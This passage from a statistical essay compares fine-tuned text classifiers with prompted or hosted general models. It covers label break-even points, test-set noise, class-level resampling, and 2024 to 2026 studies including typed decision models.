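Suppose the scores of both methods follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and the runs are independent. At the worst-case point the gap between the means is $\sigma_A+\sigma_B$, and the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$. The probability that the fine-tuned model scores lower in a single comparison is then

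$$\Pr(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sigma_A+\sigma_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With equal spreads the fraction is $\sqrt2$ and the probability is 8%. If one method hardly varies, the fraction falls towards 1 and the probability rises to 16%. At the average break-even point it is about 50%. "Worst case" is therefore a generous name, since between one user in twelve and one in six would still see the wrong method ahead.

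This rule is a version of the overlap test for error bars. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* (Nicholls, 2016) shows that the error bar on the difference between two methods is never longer than their two bars added together, whatever the correlation between the methods. The 16% is therefore an upper limit for bell-shaped scores, even when the runs aren't independent.

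In this experiment the two models' scores are probably positively correlated, because every model gets the same random seeds and so the same data splits. If the correlation were 0.5 and the spreads were equal, the fine-tuned model would score lower than the general model on the same split only 2% of the time. Pecher and colleagues' rule uses the two spreads separately, so it ignores this pairing. They could have recorded the difference for each seed and read off its percentiles, as Buckmann and Hill did.

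Bouthillier and colleagues propose training both methods on many data splits and counting the share of splits on which method A beats method B. They call A better only if that share is convincingly above 50% and its confidence interval reaches past 75%. In their simulations with 50 splits, this rule gave a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing one run of each method, and requiring a margin typical of published improvements, gave a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

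If the spreads are equal and independent, fine-tuning comes out ahead of prompting 75% of the time when the gap between them is 0.95 standard deviations, less than half the gap at the worst-case point. On SST2, fine-tuning would reach that share at about 550 labels if its lead grows steadily with each doubling of the labels. A user could justify a budget of 350, 550 or 900 labels from the same two learning curves, depending on how often they are willing to see the wrong method ahead.

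Establishing which method is better on average doesn't require any of these budgets. With 100 runs of one method and 20 of the other, the standard error of the difference between the means is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a gap of two standard deviations is about eight standard errors.

### When the other method is the unstable one

The worst-case rule adds the general model's standard deviation to its mean, so an erratic general model is harder to beat. This is odd for users, because erratic results are a reason to prefer the fine-tuned model.

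In-context learning varied most across runs, mainly because of which labelled examples were in the prompt. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) gives an extreme case. Over 200 runs on SST2 with two examples per class, Mistral-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, had a mean score of 67% and a standard deviation of 13 points. When only the choice of examples changed, the standard deviation was still 12 points. Putting labelled examples in the prompt therefore brings back the training-set variation that a zero-shot model avoids. For Zephyr, a model of the same size, the choice of examples mattered much less with ten per class than with two.

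SNIPS shows another weakness of the rule. Fine-tuning overtook in-context learning at 50 labels but never reached the worst-case point, even though the dataset has about 15,000 examples. In-context learning with Llama 3 scored almost as well as fine-tuning, perhaps because Llama 3's training data included SNIPS, as Pecher and colleagues suggest. In the 2024 experiments, RoBERTa scored 98% on SNIPS after training on 1,000 labels, which leaves little room for either method to lead.

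The size of the test set limits how small a lead the rule can recognise. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 test examples give a standard error of 0.44 points, so even two perfectly stable classifiers would have overlapping bands until one was almost 0.9 points ahead, and more training labels can't change that. With 10,000 test examples, a lead of 0.3 points would be enough, and there might well be a worst-case break-even point. A result of "never" on a task like SNIPS therefore depends as much on the size of the test set as on the two methods.

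### Why the binary tasks need more labels

Fine-tuning overtook prompting with 30 to 40 labels in every task with four or more classes, but needed at least 350 in every binary task. The number of classes may explain part of this gap, since a label that picks one of DBPedia's 14 classes can carry up to 3.8 times as much information as a yes or no. But BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, needed about 100 times as many labels as DBPedia, so something else must matter more.

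One difference is how well the general models did. The next table uses macro F1 scores from the 2024 experiments, which covered seven of the eight tasks. The middle column gives the best score among four non-OpenAI general models, each prompted with two examples per class.

| Task | Best general model, two examples per class | RoBERTa, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90% | 88% |
| CoLA | 68% | 75% |
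| MRPC | 71% | 80% |
| AG News | 84% | 86% |
| TREC | 62% | 92% |
| SNIPS | 76% | 98% |
| DBPedia | 90% | 98% |

General models are good at judging sentiment, and on SST2 the best of them beat a model trained on 1,000 labels. On TREC, which sorts questions into types such as "entity" and "description", general models were 30 points behind. The boundaries between those types follow the dataset's own conventions, which a trained model can learn from examples but a general model has to guess.

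Tasks also differ in how quickly a small model learns them. A few football headlines are enough for it to connect certain words with sport. But no particular words show that a sentence is grammatical or that two sentences have the same meaning, and two sentences with nearly the same words can have opposite labels. BoolQ is harder still because the model has to find the answer in a passage, and BERT failed to beat most of the other methods on it even with the full training data. SST2 contains single words with no sentiment, so some of its labels are close to arbitrary.

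All four tasks with many classes are about topics, question types or requests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of the kind of task. The Bank of England results suggest that the kind of task matters more. With ten labels, the regression beat GPT-4 on clickbait detection, which has two classes. The charity's split into urgent and not urgent is also binary, but words such as "flood" and "eviction" probably make it easier to learn than grammar.

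### Training variation against a test set of constant size

Pecher and colleagues kept the test set the same size while the training set grew, unlike in the random splits of a fixed group of patients. If a classifier is 82% accurate, 1,000 test examples give a standard error of 1.2 points, however many labels it was trained on. Any spread much wider than that must come mostly from training. For example, if the scores of models trained on 20 labels had a standard deviation of 5 points, test noise would account for only 6% of their variance.

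The spread of prompting results between runs directly measures the test noise. The prompt was the same each time and the general models ran on settings that remove randomness from their answers, so almost nothing changed between runs except the test examples. Prompting had the smallest spread of the three approaches to using a general model, and its spread was similar for all six models. Fine-tuning had a wide spread with few labels, but a smaller spread than prompting once training used more than about 60% of the labelled data.

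That last result is possible because test noise depends on accuracy as well as on the number of test examples. With 1,000 examples, the noise is 1.3 points at 80% accuracy and 0.4 points at 98%, so a very accurate fine-tuned model can vary less than a mediocre prompted one. Overlap between the large training sets also makes the classifiers more alike.

The 2024 experiments show how much variation remains with 1,000 labels, 800 for training and 200 for validation. To measure one source of randomness, the researchers changed it ten times with everything else fixed, took the standard deviation of the scores, and averaged it over 100 settings of everything else. The next table gives this average for BERT's random starting weights, alongside the total spread when everything changes. The test-noise column applies the binomial formula to BERT's average score, treating macro F1 as if it were accuracy.

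| Task | Total standard deviation | Test noise from the formula, 1,000 examples | Starting weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 0.36 points | 0.34 points | 0.12 points |
| SNIPS | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| AG News | 1.24 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| SST2 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| CoLA | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| TREC | 1.67 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MRPC | 2.92 | 1.39 | 2.18 |

On the topic and request tasks, test noise explains most of the total variation, so by 800 training examples the models' scores depend little on chance in training. On MRPC, changing only the starting weights moves the score more than a new test set would. On SST2 and CoLA, the two sources of variation add up to more than the total, so the formula is only a rough guide to macro F1. The Bank's regression doesn't vary with random starting weights, because its penalised fit has a single best solution for each training sample.

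Scoring every model on every test set separates training variability from test-set variability more cleanly. *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025) studied classifiers of spoken answers with training sets of 200 to 51,000 responses and test sets of 200 to 7,000. For each pair of sizes, the researchers drew five training samples and five test samples and scored every model on every test set, giving 25 results. The study aimed to measure overall variability, but the same results can be used to estimate the two sources separately. Averaging each model's five scores reduces the test noise, so the spread between models mostly reflects training. Averaging each test set's scores over the five models leaves mostly the differences between test sets. With only five samples of each kind, either standard deviation would be uncertain by about a third,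 so a study meant to separate the two sources would need more samples.

### Labels that the break-even point leaves out

The break-even points count only training labels, not the test and validation labels, which a user also has to pay for. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that results from small training sets look too good when researchers choose the settings on a large labelled development set.

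Checking the result takes even more labels. At the worst-case point on SST2, which is 900 labels, the fine-tuned model's lead over prompting is around 2.5 points, judging from test noise alone. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 20% of the reviews, a user needs about 2,500 test labels for an 80% chance of detecting that lead. A user with 900 labels in total would have to trust that their own task resembles SST2.

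Fewer labels may also be enough for someone who only wants the better classifier and doesn't need to prove that it is better. The test noise in these bands affects only the measured accuracy, so that person can ignore it and consider just the spread in true accuracy between training runs. On tasks where training is stable, the worst-case break-even point would then be close to the average one.

### GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4

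The "GPT-4" results in Pecher and colleagues come from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model. The Bank of England's GPT-4 was a different model. GPT-4o mini was run only ten times, with a prompt that the researchers had developed on Mistral-7B. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by almost a quarter, so the worst-case points that depend on it are rough.

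A stronger general model moves the break-even point further when the fine-tuned model's learning curve is flatter. If fine-tuning gains 2 points with each doubling of the labels, a general model that is 4 points better moves the break-even point by two doublings, from 350 labels to 1,400. If the curve has flattened to half a point per doubling, the same improvement moves it by eight doublings, to about 90,000. A number of labels that was enough against the general models of 2024 may therefore be far too small against newer ones. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* uses learning curves to find the new break-even point for one kind of model from 2026.

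## Trained classifiers against hosted models of 2026

The general models in the comparisons so far date from 2024 or earlier. In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a hosted model made for classification. A user sends it a text, an instruction and a closed list of options, and it returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Researchers call such services typed decision models, and OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft offer them too. Like GPT-4 in the Bank of England experiment, they work without labelled examples, but a user can include some in the request. Buckmann and Hill did not try that with GPT-4, so they left open whether a few hundred labels are more useful in a prompt or in a trained classifier.

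### The same labels in a prompt or in a classifier

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, used the same labelled texts both as prompt examples for Jev and as training data for a classifier. For each new text, a program finds the 20 most similar labelled texts and adds up to three per option to the prompt. The classifier is a logistic regression trained on embeddings from a small open model, much like the Bank's method, and runs on the user's own computer. The table shows how far Jev with examples was ahead of the classifier.

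| Labels per class | Texts | Jev's lead | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Topic tasks, development data | 14.6 points | 13.2 to 16.0 |
| 5 | 2,576 news tweets and consumer complaints | 16.7 points | 14.9 to 18.6 |
| 5 | Four mixed datasets | 10.8 points | 7.4 to 15.0 |
| 5 | 2,055 assistant requests and legal clauses | 7.5 to 7.9 points | about 6 to 9 |
| 100 | The same 2,055 texts | 2.5 to 2.6 points | about 1 to 4 |
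| 100 | Topic tasks, development data | 1.1 points | 0.0 to 2.3 |

Bodner gives no interval for the 2,055 texts. The figures in those two rows come from the paired formula, assuming that exactly one of the two methods is right on 15% of the texts. The development rows favour the classifier because Bodner chose it as the strongest of about 20 local classifiers, using the same texts that supplied the scores.

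At 100 labels per class, the 25 types of legal clause require 2,500 labels and the 150 types of assistant request require 15,000. Someone with 300 labels for a task like these has between two and 12 per class, the range in which Jev's lead was largest. The charity has only two classes, so its 200 labels could give it 100 per class.

On customer messages to a bank, the best local classifiers beat Jev by 1.3 to 1.8 points with 20 or more labels per class. On 5,606 assistant requests, legal clauses and tool choices, the classifier was about 6 points behind zero-shot Jev, which sees no examples, with five labels per class and almost 4 points ahead with 100. So with enough labels, a classifier can overtake zero-shot Jev, as it could GPT-4, but a user who puts the same labels into the request raises the score that the classifier has to beat.

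Wrong labels in a prompt can also lower accuracy. When Bodner changed 30% of the labels to a similar wrong class, Jev lost 7 points and was no longer clearly better than it was without examples. Six other decision models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them fell well below their zero-shot scores. With 10% wrong labels, Jev lost only 1.8 points.

The two methods differ little in cost. Every design Bodner priced came to less than 10 cents per 1,000 decisions in vendor fees. Privacy is the better reason to train a local classifier, because each request to the hosted model includes up to 20 labelled texts in the prompt. If the charity used this prompt, each tenant's message would go to the vendor along with messages from other tenants.

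Bodner, a researcher with no institutional affiliation, planned, approved and ran all ten rounds of experiments alone, using AI agents for the analyses. The first eight rounds took about 42 hours, and Bodner publicly archived the plan for only one round before running it. The study compared simple local classifiers with only one hosted model, Jev. Jev's lead of 8 to 17 points at five labels per class, which was repeated on different texts, would probably hold against a better classifier, but its lead of 1 to 3 points at 100 labels per class might not.

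### What 100 to 200 test items can rank

Bodner also used the stored answers to find out how many test items are needed to choose between two designs. A program drew 100 or 200 items at random and checked whether the design that scored higher on them also scored higher on the full data. The two results matched 79% to 97% of the time when the program compared Jev with and without examples. For designs only about 0.8 points apart, they matched 56% to 64% of the time, which is little better than chance.

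The paired formula gives almost the same answer for the near-ties. If two designs differ by 0.8 points and exactly one of them is right on 10% of items, the better design leads about 60% of the time on 100 items and 64% on 200. Bodner calls the observed rates optimistic because each small sample is part of the data that decided which design was better.

Choosing the wrong design from several that are nearly tied loses little accuracy. The design that won on the small sample was within 1 point of the best one 84% to 95% of the time. Large failures can be detected with far fewer labels. Decider Flash, a small Perplexity model, classified 93% of the legal clauses correctly without examples, but only 39% when the request included correctly labelled examples. Twenty labelled clauses would have been enough to notice this drop, for which Bodner found no explanation.

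### Resampling whole classes

Some of Bodner's intervals are several times wider than the binomial formula would give, because Bodner resampled whole classes instead of single texts. One experiment used complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sorted into eight financial products. Bodner trained a logistic regression on 800 complaints from 2025 and tested it on 2,000 from 2026. Between the two years, credit reporting fell from about 74% of complaints to 3%. The training sample held only five to eight examples each for mortgages, payday loans and vehicle loans. The logistic regression scored 42%, while Jev, given no examples, scored 77%.

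Bodner also tried multiplying Jev's probabilities by those of two local classifiers. This combination scored 10.9 points below Jev with examples, with an interval of 9.5 to 12.2 points when complaints are treated as roughly independent. Resampling whole classes works like the cluster bootstrap, with classes in place of authors. Each resample draws eight classes with replacement from the original eight and keeps every test complaint in them.

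The new interval runs from 5.6 to 19.2 points, five times as wide, and the combination still loses. When Bodner adjusted it for the new mix of complaints, though, its deficit fell to 2.0 points, and the result then depended on the kind of interval. The first kind runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points and excludes zero, while the second runs from −0.5 to 5.9 points and includes it.

Bodner tested which kind of interval to trust by simulating comparisons with no true difference. The simulation took real differences between two methods and gave each class's difference a random sign, so either method was equally likely to do better in any class. Intervals that treated items as independent still showed a difference 38% to 46% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Resampling classes lowered the rate to between 8.5% and 8.8% in datasets with 8 to 25 classes. A variant that includes every class and randomly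 reweights each class's deviation from the average gave a rate of about 5%.

An invented example shows where the false alarms come from. Suppose a test set has eight classes of 250 items, one method is right and the other wrong on 20% of the items, and the two methods differ by 6 points in every class, with a coin toss deciding which is better. The ordinary standard error of the overall difference is 1 point. But eight coin tosses usually split unevenly, and this alone gives the overall difference a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The ordinary test therefore gives a significant result about 40% of the time. With 1,000 items per class it does so 65% of the time, because extra items shrink the ordinary standard error but don't reduce the variation from the coin tosses.

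In each of those trials, one method really is better on those eight classes. The false alarm is the conclusion that it would also be better on other classes. A researcher who wants a general rule for decision models needs the wider interval. The charity will only ever sort messages into urgent and not urgent, so the ordinary paired interval is enough. It couldn't use the wider one anyway, because half of all resamples of two classes would contain only one of them.

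### Learning curves against Jev

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* has the fullest learning curves comparing trained classifiers with one of these models, Jev. The researchers trained classifiers on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and sometimes 5,000 labels, and on the full training set. One was DeBERTa-v3-large, a pre-trained model in the BERT family. Another was Qwen3.5-4B, an open general model with four billion parameters, which they tuned on 100, 500 or 2,500 labels by training a small set of added weights. Jev answered zero-shot, with a one-sentence description of each option.

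They scored every system by macro F1. For a budget of $b$ labels, they trained $K$ models on different samples and calculated their average lead over Jev:

$$\Delta(b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_1(s_{b,k})-F_1(\text{Jev}).$$

Here $s_{b,k}$ is the $k$th model trained on $b$ labels, and $K$ was five for DeBERTa and three for Qwen. The 95% interval comes from a bootstrap that redraws both the trained models and the test examples, so it reflects both training variation and test noise. The researchers consider a classifier to have overtaken Jev at the smallest budget where the whole interval is above zero.

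| Task | Classes | Test examples | Jev's macro F1 | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake | Labels for tuned Qwen to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 1,924 | 51% | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial phrases | 3 | 970 | 75% | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 500 | 92% | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | 1,076 | 91% | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
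| Assistant requests | 150 | 4,500 | 98% | Not with all 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, barely |

With 100 labels, tuned Qwen led Jev by 8.5 points on financial phrases (interval 5.2 to 11.9) and by 7.0 on hate speech (4.4 to 9.5). DeBERTa trained on 100 labels trailed Jev by 76 points on the 150 kinds of assistant request, partly because 50 of them had no training example. Even when trained on every label, DeBERTa led Jev on this task by 0.4 points (interval just below zero to 0.8).

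Some of these label budgets would be smaller with more test data. On financial phrases, DeBERTa's average score passed Jev's at about 230 labels, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only at the 500-label step. On question types, with 500 test examples, tuned Qwen was ahead on average at 500 labels, but its interval still included zero.

The study's budgets also understate how many labels were used, because the researchers chose settings at every budget with the full development set, which has between 498 and 2,994 labels depending on the task. The hate speech result for 250 training labels therefore rests on almost 2,200 labels. When they chose settings from within the budget, DeBERTa still overtook Jev on home-assistant requests between 2,500 and 5,000 labels, but tuned Qwen no longer overtook it on the 150 kinds of request. The interval is also a little too narrow. Redrawing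 from three trained models understates the spread between them by about 18%, and redrawing from five by about 11%, for the reason Hesterberg gives for small samples generally. The interval describes the average of several trained models, while a user trains one.

The question types come from TREC, one of the tasks on which Pecher and colleagues compared older models. Fine-tuned models overtook prompting on it with about 30 labels. The small models have hardly changed since. RoBERTa scored 92% with 1,000 labels in Pecher and colleagues' experiments, and DeBERTa needs between 1,000 and 2,500 to pass Jev's 92%. The general models have improved since those experiments, in which the best of four scored 62% with two examples per class. Some of that improvement may come from exposure to the test questions, which have been public for over 20 years. Nimble-9B, another typed decision model, scored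 87% on them in one release and 96% in a later one whose training data included public TREC questions.

A newer model isn't always more accurate. Jev classified 74.4% of 970 financial sentences correctly, and the binomial formula gives an interval of 71.7% to 77.1%. GPT-4 scored about 82% on the same dataset in the Bank's experiment in late 2023, although the prompt and the test sentences were different. Typed decision models are small and cheap by design, so comparisons with them probably understate what a flagship model can do on some tasks.

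### Naive Bayes and open models of up to a trillion parameters

Sada and colleagues compared Naive Bayes, the word-counting classifier, with the largest general models in these studies. They tested five open-weight models, with between 27 billion and one trillion parameters, on AG News articles. Naive Bayes, trained on 10,000 labels, scored 89.1%. The smallest of the five, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 89.0% zero-shot, and the others scored between 83.2% and 88.2%. Sada and colleagues attribute one very large model's weak score to long-winded reasoning about a simple choice, so a different prompt might have helped it.

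The near-tie is less close than it looks, because Naive Bayes was tested on 2,000 articles and the language models on only 500 of them. In another experiment in the paper, which passes Naive Bayes's least certain articles to the language model, Naive Bayes scores 85.6% and the language model 88.8%, probably on the shared 500. Sada and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 from McNemar's test, which fits a lead of 16 articles in 500 with about 78 discordant ones. A gap of 0.1 points, less than one article in 500, can't produce that p-value.

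The paper gives no interval for the gap in accuracy. With 78 discordant articles, the paired formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 6.7 points around the language model's 3.2-point lead. The result the paper calls "indistinguishable" is therefore consistent with anything from a tie to a lead of more than 6 points. Naive Bayes would rarely score 3.5 points lower on a random 500 of the 2,000 articles than on the whole set, so its two runs may also differ in some other way.

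On the tweets about financial news, Naive Bayes beat the same language model by 8.7 points. Sada and colleagues give neither a test size nor an interval for this comparison, but the p-value of 0.002 implies a standard error of about 2.8 points, and so an interval of roughly 3 to 14 points. The language model scored 73.0% without examples in the prompt and 70.6% with five, and a model with 397 billion parameters scored 63.6%.

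Neither result supports choosing Naive Bayes with only a few hundred labels. On AG News, it needed around 10,000 labels to approach the language model, whereas the fine-tuned models of Pecher and colleagues overtook prompting with 40 labels on the same dataset. On Amazon reviews, it never caught up. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained model, was already better than Naive Bayes on both datasets at about 250 labels. Pre-trained models and embeddings already contain much information about which words have similar meanings, which word counts lack.

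### How a stronger model would move the break-even point

None of the three studies compares a trained classifier with a flagship model of late 2026. Bodner tested one general chat model from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation, gpt-6-luna, on 399 requests that each called for one of 20 software tools. Labelled examples in the prompt raised its accuracy by 12.2 points. If the examples changed the result on 20% of the requests, the paired formula gives a 90% margin of ±3.5 points. Bodner compared the local classifiers only with Jev, so the gap between them and gpt-6-luna is unknown.

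The learning curves against Jev allow a rough estimate of how many labels DeBERTa would need to match a better hosted model. On financial phrases, DeBERTa matched Jev with about 230 labels and was almost 12 points ahead with all 3,090, a gain of about 3 points each time the labels doubled. At that rate, DeBERTa would need two more doublings, or around 900 labels, to match a model 6 points better than Jev. It would need fewer if the curve flattens as it rises, as learning curves usually do. On home-assistant requests, a hosted model 4 points better than Jev would stay ahead of DeBERTa even with DeBERTa trained on all 7,871 labels.

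Hate speech is different, because a flagship model would have to beat Jev by 19 points to match DeBERTa trained on the full data. Part of that gap arises because Jev applies the hate speech label more broadly than the annotators did. Across the development texts, the three decision models in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, including Jev, put 44% to 58% of their total probability on hate speech, while the annotators gave that label to 31% of the texts. A more capable model could still draw the line between hateful and merely offensive texts differently from the annotators, as GPT-4 probably did with clickbait.
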